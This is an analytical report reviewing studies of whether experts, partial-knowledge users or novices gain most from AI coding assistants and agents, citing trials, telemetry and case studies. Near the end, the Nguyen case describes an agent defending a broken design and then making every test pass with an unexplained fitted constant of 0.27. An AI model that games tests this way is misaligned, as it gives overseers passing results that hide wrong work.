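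The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting, and somewhat more time with no visible activity on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand.

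Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, although these developers were experts in their projects and only 44% had used the tool before. Becker and colleagues found that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that the slowdown remained after excluding each person's first eight issues with AI. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was faster with AI, but another, who later reported over 100 hours of use before the trial, was slower. On average, the two showed roughly no effect.

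The tools tested are now well out of date, and a METR follow-up found signs of a speed-up with the tools of late 2025, though METR considers the data unreliable. A speed-up would not by itself count against the argument about partial knowledge. In the invented example, the developer goes from losing 17% to saving 67% when the assistant improves, but she still gains less than the veteran.

### Familiar and unfamiliar issues

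The most useful part of the trial for judging whether expertise caused the slowdown is a comparison between issues, because an average over all 246 can't show this. Before each coin toss, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). They also rated how much they would need documentation, reference material or web searches. Becker and colleagues split the issues into two groups on each rating and estimated the effect of AI in each group. AI slowed developers down more on the types of task they knew well, and more on issues they could handle without looking much up.

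Becker and colleagues call this "moderate evidence", which seems about right. They had ratings only for the later half of the issues, so each group was small, and they set the dividing lines to make the groups roughly equal in size. They also examined 21 possible influences on the result, enough that a few will look meaningful by luck, and they warn that the trial is too small for reliable conclusions about so many subgroups.

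The finding is also narrower than the argument needs. A larger loss on familiar issues does not show a gain on unfamiliar ones. Even the unfamiliar issues were in projects the developers had worked on for years, so the trial compares experts doing routine work with experts doing less routine work, and covers only the upper part of the scale of expertise.

The developers' own notes support this. One used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at events such as a commit) for the first time and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another learned to write a kind of test that was new to them. For a third, the assistant found a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known about. But one wrote that for the maintainer of a very specialised part of the code, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". As a group, the developers misjudged their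 average gain by about 40 percentage points, so the three-hour estimate should not be taken at face value.

The developers seem to have judged where AI would help better than how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on the issues where they had predicted the largest savings, about a third of their time or more. The smaller the predicted saving, the larger the slowdown.

### Is it the expert or the codebase?

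Nearly everyone in the METR trial knew the code very well, and nearly everyone worked in a large, old codebase. Either fact could explain the slowdown. In the time model, knowing the code makes the left-hand side smaller, because there is little to find out. A large codebase full of unwritten rules makes the right-hand side bigger, because the assistant makes more mistakes and the user spends longer finding them. An experienced developer who is new to the codebase would help distinguish the two explanations, because the assistant should slow that developer down if the size of the codebase caused the slowdown, but speed them up if familiarity with the code did.

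Becker and colleagues include both among the five factors that probably contributed. Developers complained that the assistant made strange changes in distant parts of the code and behaved like a new contributor who didn't know where edits belonged. One said that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, and that such knowledge was very hard to convey to the model.

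The software engineer Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, finds expertise the more convincing explanation. He writes that he fixes bugs in code he knows well much faster than the models of mid-2025, and that he mostly uses AI when he is slightly outside his comfort zone. He also adds his own explanation, that almost all the projects he could identify were libraries or compilers, which demand more care than, say, an internal dashboard because other programs depend on them. This second explanation would apply to newcomers as much as to experts.

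The split between familiar and unfamiliar issues helps a little here, because all the issues came from large projects and familiarity still seemed to matter. It doesn't settle the question, because Becker and colleagues did not generally adjust for differences between developers, so the split compares people as well as issues. If the developers with the most complicated projects also tended to rate themselves as experts, the effect of project complexity would look like an effect of familiarity.

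Studies of people working in unfamiliar code should be better evidence, and they generally find gains. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025), ten students extended a web application they had not seen before. They had almost exactly the kind of partial knowledge the argument is about. They had done well in a web-development course and completed a project of at least three months outside it, but they knew nothing about this codebase. With Copilot they finished 35% faster and made 50% more progress. However, everyone worked without Copilot first, so some of the improvement may come from having just done a very similar task in the same code.

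In the first of the two tasks in *Echoes of AI*, the median time was 30.7% shorter for participants with an assistant than for those without. Many participants were unfamiliar with the technology, and the assistant made it easier to get started.

*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026) used a larger system, with 35,000 lines of code in 227 files. The researchers recruited ten advanced students who had worked as junior developers and randomly gave half of them ChatGPT with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time of the sessions in early 2025. Both groups could search the web. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the change within the three-hour limit, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a lead at least this large about one time in four. Nine of the ten participants got stuck at some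 point, and the researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes helped people get unstuck and sometimes made things worse.

This evidence doesn't show whether the gains came from the participants' lack of familiarity with the code or from the ease with which an assistant handles a small project, because the unfamiliar codebases were also small. The application that Shihab and colleagues used had 3,818 lines, roughly a three-hundredth of the average project in the METR trial, and even the larger system was only about a thirtieth of that average.

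*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programming productivity published between 2022 and 2025. It expressed effects in standard deviations to compare studies that used different measures. The gain was large in laboratory experiments, at 0.73, but averaged 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. The type of setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Results did not differ significantly between students, experienced programmers and mixed groups (p = 0.14).

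This is weaker evidence for the codebase explanation than it seems, even though the setting made a difference and the type of participant apparently did not. Participants in a laboratory are nearly always new to the code, while open-source developers usually know theirs, so the setting partly reflects familiarity. The division into students and experienced programmers reflects general experience, which is not what the argument is about. Maier and colleagues also warn that they may have had too few studies to detect differences between groups of participants.

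We still lack a trial with capable programmers who are new to a million-line project. Goedecke says he would like to see METR's trial repeated on unfamiliar codebases, and that he might have to reconsider his view if AI still slowed people down. Without such a trial, my guess is that both explanations are partly right, but that only the one based on codebase size will weaken as agents improve. Better agents can search a large codebase and pick up many of its conventions, so the part of the slowdown that came from size should fade. But experts will still need little time to do the work unaided. If an expert could finish a task in an hour by herself, an assistant can save her at most an hour, and a larger gain would have to come from work she would not otherwise have attempted.

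## The case that experts gain most

An expert who finishes a task early with an assistant's help starts another one, so the invented figures for the late-payment fee look different over a whole day. Suppose each of the three people at the invoicing company spends eight hours on similar tasks, either alone or with the strong assistant.

| Invented figures, tasks per day | Developer (expert) | Veteran (partial knowledge) | Graduate (newcomer) |
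|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| With the strong assistant | 24 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Extra tasks | 16 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Multiple of unaided output | 3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The developer saved the fewest minutes per task but adds the most work per day, if the company has 24 such tasks to give her. The veteran still has the largest multiple.

Willison and others write that AI amplifies expertise, which could mean that an assistant multiplies everyone's output by roughly the same factor. The best developers would then add the most work, but the ratio between their output and a graduate's wouldn't change. It could also mean that the factor rises with skill, so that the ratio grows too. Most studies report percentage changes, which would be larger for experts only if the factor rises with skill.

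### What skill adds

The argument for the bolder claim is that getting good work out of an assistant takes skill. When the invoicing developer gives an agent the late-payment fee task, she tells it at the start which clients are exempt and which rounding rule applies. She has it write the calculation before changing the printed invoice, so she can test the amounts before anything depends on them. If it starts editing an unrelated file, she notices within a minute and stops it. The graduate, who doesn't know about the exempt clients, describes the whole job in one sentence and looks at the result when the agent has finished.

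In the time model, an expert's habits shorten reading and repair and make her less likely to miss a fault. The reply to the earlier objection that extra judgment soon stops helping is that people give better agents bigger jobs, which contain more decisions to specify and more places to go wrong.

Experts may also be able to supervise more work at once. Suppose an agent works alone for A minutes on each task and needs S minutes of a person's attention for instructions and checking. One person can then keep (A + S) / S agents busy and finish a task every S minutes. If A is 40 and the developer needs 10 minutes per task, she can run five agents and finish six tasks an hour. If the graduate needs 30 minutes per task, he can keep two or three agents busy and finish two tasks an hour. Their output depends on how quickly they can say what they want and recognise whether they got it, rather than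 on how fast they type or how long the task would take them unaided. The formula overstates output for both of them because it ignores the time lost in switching between unrelated problems.

### AI-written Python on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026), the study behind the Utrecht University summary mentioned above, is the most prominent evidence that experts gain most. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues measured how much AI-written code each developer published, whereas most studies record only who had access to a tool.

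To do this, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts code into human-written and AI-written. For the human examples, they used Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) written in 2018, before capable models existed, and some from later years because programming styles change. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Each AI function therefore did roughly the same job as a human one, so the classifier had to learn differences in style and structure. On functions it had not seen in training, it scored 0.96 on a standard measure, meaning that if given one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI 96% of the time.

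Daniotti and colleagues then ran the classifier on five million functions from more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers between 2019 and the end of 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States and the rest in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the US, up from about 5% in 2022 according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, where most of the researchers work. In the Utrecht summary, the 37% rate of AI use is for people who had just joined GitHub, and the 27% rate is for the site's longest-standing users.

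To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared US developers with themselves at different times. In outline, their model is

commits of developer i in quarter t = aᵢ + bₜ + β × (AI share of i's code in t) + error,

where aᵢ captures whatever is constant about the developer, such as talent, and bₜ captures whatever changed for everyone in that quarter. A developer who went from no AI code to 29% made 3.6% more commits. For senior developers the rise was 6.2%, and for early-career developers Daniotti and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They looked for thresholds and curves in the relation and found little sign of any. If it is a straight line, a senior who moved from no AI code to nothing else would commit a little over a fifth more.

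Many people expect AI to help less experienced workers catch up, Wachs says in Corvinus University's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), but "the gap is widening, not closing". The researchers think this is because senior developers interpret AI code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. Cui and colleagues found the opposite at Microsoft, where newer developers had the larger estimated gains.

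The data could also fit other explanations. Daniotti and colleagues cite a study by Hoffmann and others in which access to AI let senior developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding. A senior who used to spend half her week managing a project has much more time to move into coding than a junior does. Her commits could rise faster than the junior's even if the assistant helped them equally with each piece of code.

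Experience is also hard to measure from GitHub data. The researchers treat people who joined the site recently as early-career developers, but some will be veterans who spent many years on private company code. The data also cover only public Python projects, so they would miss a junior developer who became much faster at a paid job. The model removes fixed differences between people, but it can't remove the selection effect when a new project leads someone to commit more and use more AI at the same time.

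The classifier's errors could also affect the comparison between seniors and juniors. Random errors in measuring AI use bias the estimated effect towards zero, so Daniotti and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. This bias would be stronger for users who published only a few functions in a quarter, because a share of AI-written code calculated from a few functions is noisy. If early-career users publish less, measurement error may hide some of their gain. Seniors might also rewrite more of the assistant's code, so that the classifier labels it as human-written. Their measured use would then be too low and their estimated gain per unit of use too high.

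The study is good evidence that seniors' public output rose along with their use of AI up to the end of 2024, when people mostly used autocomplete and chatbots. The evidence that juniors gained nothing is weaker, because a real effect can be too small or too noisy to reach statistical significance.

### Seniors in unfamiliar libraries

The same developers also tried more new combinations of libraries (packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or querying a database). Daniotti and colleagues' model predicts 2.7% more of these combinations at the US average level of AI use. To check whether assistants were simply adding obscure packages to people's code, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries, and again with libraries grouped into 124 broad categories. The results changed little. Again, only experienced developers showed the effect.

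Daniotti and colleagues interpret this as seniors expanding into new areas of software, but it fits the claim about partial knowledge just as well. A developer with fifteen years of Python who imports her first mapping library is an expert in programming and in Python but a beginner in that library. She doesn't know the names of its functions and would take a long time to find them unaided. But she knows what a sensible function call looks like, how to test one, and what to do when it fails. Barke and colleagues similarly observed in 2022 that even people who knew a language well used Copilot to explore as soon as a task needed an unfamiliar library.

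For a recent beginner, nearly every library is new. If lacking knowledge were enough to produce a gain, early-career developers should have expanded the most, but they showed no measurable expansion. This result counts against the view that beginners gain most, but it doesn't separate the other two views. Separating them would require splitting the seniors' extra commits into those using familiar libraries and those using new ones. Large gains in familiar libraries would favour the view that experts gain most. If the gains came mainly from new libraries, they would depend on the seniors' lack of expertise in those libraries.

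A developer may use a library every day at work before it first appears in her public code. In that case, her apparent expansion into a new library would be an expert publishing the kind of code she already knew how to write.

### Who accepts an agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's trial chose, made its agent the default way of generating code. The agent belongs to the next generation of tools, the supervised agents that spread from early 2025. Schulz summarises the results on Cursor's behalf in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, and Cursor has a commercial interest in them.

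According to a newsletter summary, RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already had Cursor with 8 that did not. Weekly merged pull requests at the organisations with Cursor rose by 39% relative to the trend at those without it. Teams did not undo merged changes significantly more often in the following six months. The average pull request contained about as many edited lines and files as before, so the rise doesn't seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But with only eight comparison organisations, one or two unusual ones could change the estimate considerably.

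The 39% is an average across whole organisations, with no separate figures for juniors and seniors. Sarkar's evidence about experience is instead about how often developers accept the agent's code. Across 86,665 developers, those with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted it about 6% more often relative to the average. For example, if the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, the more experienced one would accept 53%. Junior developers, however, accepted more suggestions from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete.

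Schulz writes that Cursor had expected less experienced developers to use and accept the agent more, and offers three possible reasons for the opposite result: experienced developers may give the agent better instructions and background information, may be more confident in judging its work, or may have better-defined tasks, which an agent can complete in fewer rounds. Better instructions would mean a larger gain from the same tool, as the amplifier argument predicts. The effect of confidence is less clear, because a confident developer might save checking time or might accept more mistakes. If the difference comes from better-defined tasks, a junior with the same tasks might do just as well.

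Seniors more often asked the agent for a plan before it wrote any code, which gives some support to the idea that they instruct it better. In a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of the requests that opened a conversation asked for code straight away. Sarkar, quoted in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, thinks that programming may be turning from typing into "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". Juniors are more likely to need help with the next line, which autocomplete supplies. Using an agent requires a clear description of the whole change, which is closer to what seniors practise.

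But acceptance rate is a poor measure of gain. Seniors at Ant Group accepted suggestions about as often as juniors did, yet showed no significant rise in output.

### Google's trial

A randomised trial can measure the gain more directly. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 Google software engineers in June and July 2024. Half used three AI features in Google's internal editor, and half worked with the features switched off. The features were autocomplete, a tool that adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and a tool that wrote or changed code in response to a typed request. None was an agent.

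Each engineer had to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. They started from ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines and finished when all the tests passed. They had all worked at Google for at least a year and knew C++, the language of the task, so they resembled the invoicing company's veteran more than its graduate or its expert.

Participants with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjusting for experience and working habits, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time by 21%. The confidence interval runs from a 40% cut to a 3% increase, and the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

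Engineers in the trial took about 15% less time with each step up Google's job ladder. This figure covers everyone, including the half who worked without AI, so it shows that seniors are quicker at this kind of task but not whether AI helps them more. Whether they gain more depends on whether the difference between working with and without AI grows with seniority.

Paradis and colleagues predicted that AI would help senior developers more. The estimate leaned slightly that way, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.706). They rejected their prediction, though their discussion still suggests that seniors may benefit more. The trial doesn't support that suggestion, but it doesn't rule it out either, because 96 people are enough to detect a large average effect but far too few to compare the effects across several levels of seniority. The trial also included no real beginners.

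Daily coding time looks more promising for the amplifier argument. Engineers who coded for five or more hours a day seemed to gain more than those who coded less. The coefficients on the logarithm of time imply that AI cut the time by about 35% for the heavy coders (1 − e^(−0.14 − 0.29)) and 13% for the others (1 − e^(−0.14)). The −0.29 difference has a standard error of the same size, so the gap could easily be chance. But Peng and colleagues found the same pattern among freelancers in 2022, with better statistical support. Paradis and colleagues think daily practice may help people check and edit AI code quickly.

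However, the more senior engineers in the Google trial coded for fewer hours a day. If daily coding practice makes the tools more useful, mid-level developers who write code all day may gain most, and a chief architect who mostly attends meetings could gain less.

### Heavy users

Companies that sell coding tools often support the case for amplification by comparing their heaviest users with everyone else. In *CFOs and the new economics of AI*, Topoleski cites Cursor's Developer Habits Report from spring 2026. A developer at the 99th percentile produced 46 times as many AI-assisted lines per day as the median active user. For merged pull requests per week, the 99th percentile was 15 times the median. Topoleski concludes that "a small number of people are getting an enormous amount of leverage".

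Those ratios don't measure leverage because they don't show what the same people produced without AI. Daniotti and colleagues cite research going back to 1968 showing that programmers differed enormously in output long before these tools existed. If the top developers already merged 12 times as many pull requests as the median, AI has changed the gap little, but if they used to merge three times as many, it has changed the gap a lot.

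Cursor's data on running several agents at once are the most direct evidence that some people supervise more work than others. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that 86.6% of the most engaged users opened a new conversation with an agent while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. When two or more other agents were running, the figures were 40.4% and 3.1%. Cursor also reports on its Insights page that, on 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users had agents that launch further agents, compared with 15% of users in the middle band.

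Cursor ranks its users by how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they consume. Running several agents at once consumes more tokens, which helps put a person in the top group. The ranking doesn't measure skill, and a novice who leaves four agents running on a hopeless project would count as highly engaged. The presence of parallel work in the top group is therefore not evidence that expertise lets people run more agents.

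Data from GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, allow a better comparison because GitClear tracks the same developers over time. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) describes GitClear's study of more than 2,000 developers from late 2024 to late 2025. Regular and power users of AI produced roughly four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, but the heavy users had already been among the most productive developers the year before. Compared with their own earlier output, regular users produced 12% more and power users 81% more, while non-users produced about 2% less, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

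A rough calculation shows that AI can account for only a small part of the gap. If regular users now produce four times as much as non-users, and their output grew by 12% over the past year while non-users' output fell by 2%, then a year earlier they already produced about 4 × 0.98 / 1.12 = 3.5 times as much. The calculation mixes medians and averages, so the exact figure means little. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* discusses such "correlation traps". *The AI Multiplier Effect*, from GitClear's study partner GitKraken, gives somewhat different growth rates of 25% for regular users, 85% for power users and 3% for non-users. The rates for regular users and non-users would still put the earlier gap above three to one.

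The growth of 81% or 85% among power users is the best figure here for the view that experts gain most, since the strongest developers also grew fastest. GitKraken warns that the group is small. The same selection effect also applies, because the group consists of people who used AI heavily that year, perhaps for a large new project. A person's growth also depends on both how much she used the tool and how much each use helped. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that the most senior developers had been "the most voracious adopters". If so, greater use could explain their faster growth even if they were no more skilled at using AI.

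Group averages of this kind also change for reasons unrelated to AI. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, found in its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* that daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week and non-users 1.5, up from 2.2 and 1.2 in the previous report. The median rose more for non-users than for daily users. Perhaps the slowest non-users had started using AI and so left the group, or perhaps the quarter was busier.

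Counts of merged work also leave out the time experts spend reviewing code written by other people's assistants, which could offset some of the gain on their own code. Strong developers' heavy use of the tools is still some evidence that they find them worthwhile, but 69% of the developers in METR's trial kept using Cursor after the study, even though AI had slowed them down.

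## Knowing how to code versus knowing the problem

The invoicing company also employs an accountant. She has never written a program, but she knows how late-payment fees enter the books, which clients have agreed other terms, and roughly what the fees should total each month. Most studies so far rank people by programming experience, so they would place her at the bottom, below the graduate, who writes Python but has never closed a month's accounts. If an agent can write the Python, the accountant may be better placed than the graduate to build a fee calculator.

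A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about accounting, so it can supply general accounting rules to the graduate. But it can't identify which clients have agreed to different terms unless someone provides that information. Whether an agent can supply missing knowledge may therefore depend less on whether the knowledge concerns code or accounting than on whether someone has to tell the agent about it.

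### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and answered fixed questions about it, and the researchers worked with the totals without reading the sessions themselves. They left out automated use and sessions run through other companies' editors.

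The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which language to use. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction.

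The model also rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely she gave directions, what she asked Claude to check, and which of them more often corrected the other. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

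Anthropic's strictest measure of success is verified success, which requires the model to judge that the user achieved their goal and the transcript to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Novices reached at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% at the higher levels. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, by people in the same broad group of occupations.

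The difference was larger when something went wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same step. Novices then reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices failed without producing any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts also got about 12 actions out of each instruction, compared with five for novices.

Occupation mattered much less. The model could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, though managers did slightly better than the software workers. On the looser measure, the two groups were almost level, at 89% and 88%. Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer the agent depends more on knowing the subject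 than on knowing how to code, and that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit.

### Success rates and gains

Everyone in this study used Claude, so its figures are success rates, not gains. If novices would have succeeded in 2% of their sessions without Claude and experts in 25%, novices gained more. If experts would have succeeded in only 10%, experts gained more. The data don't show which is closer to the truth.

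The comparison between occupations has the same problem. A lawyer who could never have written her script owes the whole result to the agent, while an engineer might have written his in an hour. Their success rates could be similar even though the lawyer gained much more. But the occupational percentages appear to be shares of sessions without the adjustment for kind and value of work, so the lawyer may also have attempted something easier.

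The way Anthropic measured expertise may matter more. The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success is a passing test, so a user who asks for tests earns a higher expertise rating and also creates the evidence that her session succeeded. When a session goes badly, Claude has more reason to correct the user, which makes her look like a novice.

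Novices still did worse on the looser measure of success, which depends less on such evidence. They failed to reach even partial success in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% to 9% for users at intermediate level and above. So I think some of the relation between expertise and success is real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic itself says such classifiers are hard to validate, and that it can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

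Occupation is also a poor guide to who can program. Many scientists and financial analysts write code every week, and lawyers who use a command-line tool are not typical of their profession. The model was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so it may have classified some professional developers of legal software as lawyers. Both problems would make people outside software look more successful than non-programmers really are.

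Anthropic uses the term "domain expertise" more broadly than this report does. In its example of an expert conversation, the user shows deep knowledge of the codebase and the technical environment. An engineer who knows her own system well can therefore earn a high rating without knowing anything about accounting. The study is evidence that knowing the task helps, but it doesn't separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the code, so it can't show that subject knowledge matters more.

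Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and the claim that people without a coding background can use it well helps sales. In January 2026 the company launched Cowork, a version for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team wanted "to make it much easier for non-programmers" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*). This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent tests of the claim.

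### Programming knowledge when the code is hidden

One such test, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, is *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026). In it, 100 students built small web applications by typing requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They could try out the running application but not see its code. They copied a sample application, added a feature to one, and built another from a set of requirements. A grader who knew nothing about the students scored each feature.

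Since every student could explore a working sample first, knowledge of the subject hardly varied. The students did differ in their knowledge of computing, which the researchers measured with a standard test of introductory concepts, and in their writing, which they measured with an essay. Success at vibe coding correlated at 0.39 with scores on the computing test and at 0.29 with essay grades. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computing scores fell to 0.28, and the correlation with essay grades fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant.

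Together, computing knowledge and writing accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Programming knowledge helped even though nobody could read or edit a line of code. Someone who has studied programming may describe behaviour more completely, or guess better what has gone wrong when a button does nothing. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the advantage, since more frequent users of language models did slightly worse.

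The study has no group without AI, so, like Anthropic's, it measures how well people did with AI, not how much AI helped them. It also included no real novices, because every student had taken an introductory computer science course and had used a language model for programming. Such a narrow range of knowledge tends to weaken correlations, so the advantage of computing knowledge might have been larger if the study had included people like the invoicing company's accountant.

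### Consultants doing data science

An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, did include a group without AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, ran it in March and April 2024. They randomly gave half the volunteers ChatGPT with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and a short training in how to use it. The others received training in using Google and sites where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

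- writing Python to clean and merge two sets of sales data and find the top customers
- correcting a flawed statistical analysis and interpreting its results
- building a model from past football results and judging how far an investor could rely on it.

The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 got wrong when a person simply handed them over. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average score fell below that benchmark. "Some coding" means people who said they could code but were not experts. The football task has its own scale, so its rows can't be compared with the others.

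| Points below the data scientists | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, everyone | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Python, never coded | 71 | 16 | 55 |
| Python, some coding | 56 | 5 | 51 |
| Statistics, everyone | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Statistics, some coding | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Football model, everyone | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Football model, some coding | 47 | 20 | 27 |

The figures for people who had never coded come from BCG's own account, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024).

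On the Python task, ChatGPT made up for most of the coding knowledge that consultants lacked, and those who had never coded gained slightly more than those who had. But the non-coders were still familiar with the problem. Sack and colleagues point out that consultants often clean data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like. The instructions also explained how to treat missing, duplicate and junk entries, because the researchers wanted to test coding separately from knowing which steps to take. The consultants could therefore specify what the code should do and check the result.

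The instructions for the football model left more open. The consultants had to decide what "predictable" meant and choose a method, and ChatGPT often misunderstood the goal if they pasted in the whole task. Consultants who could already code gained 27 points, compared with an average of 17, so those with less coding experience must have gained less than 17. Only 298 people submitted this task across both arms, so the difference between the groups may be partly luck. It still fits the argument that partial knowledge brings the largest gain when the assistant makes mistakes. On the two tasks where the assistant was more reliable, people with the least coding experience gained most.

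Sack and colleagues found that, among consultants using ChatGPT, those with some coding experience scored 10 to 20 points above the rest on every task, including the one that needed no code. They suspect the reason is an "engineering mindset", the habit of splitting a problem into checkable parts. That might also explain the result in Zurich. But people who learn to code may also tend to be more comfortable with numbers already.

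The Python score is the share of ten necessary steps that a person got right, relative to the data scientists' share. Only five people with ChatGPT got all ten right, out of 167 who submitted the task, and nobody did without it. One wrong step can put the wrong customer at the top of the list, so work that scores 86% of the benchmark may still be unusable. The data scientists who set the benchmark worked without AI, so the experiment didn't measure how much AI would have helped them. Half the original volunteers never finished, although Wiles and colleagues found that the main results held under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts. BCG and OpenAI staff helped design the study. GPT-4 is far behind the agents of late 2026, which could probably do the Python task alone.

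After the tasks, the researchers took ChatGPT away and asked everyone five technical questions about topics such as filtering rows in Python and handling missing data. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, and even those who had just done the Python task did no better on the Python question. Wiles and colleagues call ChatGPT an exoskeleton because the consultants could do the work only while they had it. The consultants had only 90 minutes per task and did not know that questions would follow, so this is weak evidence about what months of use would teach. The questions also tested concepts, and the consultants never had to repeat a task without ChatGPT.

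Using ChatGPT also made people worse at judging its abilities. On four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chance of answering correctly 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. Newcomers who rely on the tool most may therefore be the worst at knowing when to doubt it.

In the Python task, people planned and AI executed, as in Anthropic's data, but other kinds of work can divide differently. In *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), staff from different departments of a large British firm planned an article and then wrote it. According to Fortune (2026), AI helped outsiders plan as well as specialists, but technology staff still wrote worse articles than the specialists. An outline may be generic enough for a model to supply, whereas the finished article depends on knowing the readers. Writing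 is only an analogy for software, but the result is evidence against any fixed rule that people plan and AI executes.

### Knowledge that the agent did not bring up

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026), a physicist's record of one project, gives a closer look at what subject knowledge adds. Nguyen spent 12 working days and 57 sessions supervising Claude Code as it built a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. At every stage, the agent could check its numbers against correct ones from an established program for the same calculation.

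Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, mostly errors in units, conventions or copied formulas. It solved two others faster after he noticed that some numbers were the wrong size. The remaining three needed a physicist. In the worst case, the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could never give the right answer, because it treated a smoothing effect as the same in all directions, when the effect depends on the direction of observation. Each adjustment improved one output and made another worse.

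Nguyen first tried advice that anyone could give, telling the agent that its whole design might be wrong and asking it to reconsider. The agent defended the design and kept making adjustments. When he named the physical effect, it recognised that a second section of the existing program, which it had read weeks earlier, dealt with that effect. It then rebuilt the code in a single session, and the largest errors fell from 86% to between 1% and 2%.

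The agent then removed most of the remaining error by multiplying one term by 0.27, a number it had found by trial and error. Every test passed. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory. It had no basis there, and it would have given wrong predictions for any universe whose properties differed slightly from those in the tests. The correct fix took three lines and needed no adjusted number. An accountant could catch the same sort of error in a script that reached the right total for March by adding an unexplained 27 euros.

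This is one person's account of his own project, and he had no comparison with another supervisor or a later agent. He could also program, so the case is not evidence about non-programmers. Newer agents may well find the effect without help. The case is still useful because the missing knowledge was neither secret nor specific to the project. The agent had read the relevant code but did not connect it with the failure until someone who understood the physics asked about it.

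### Software that its makers cannot read

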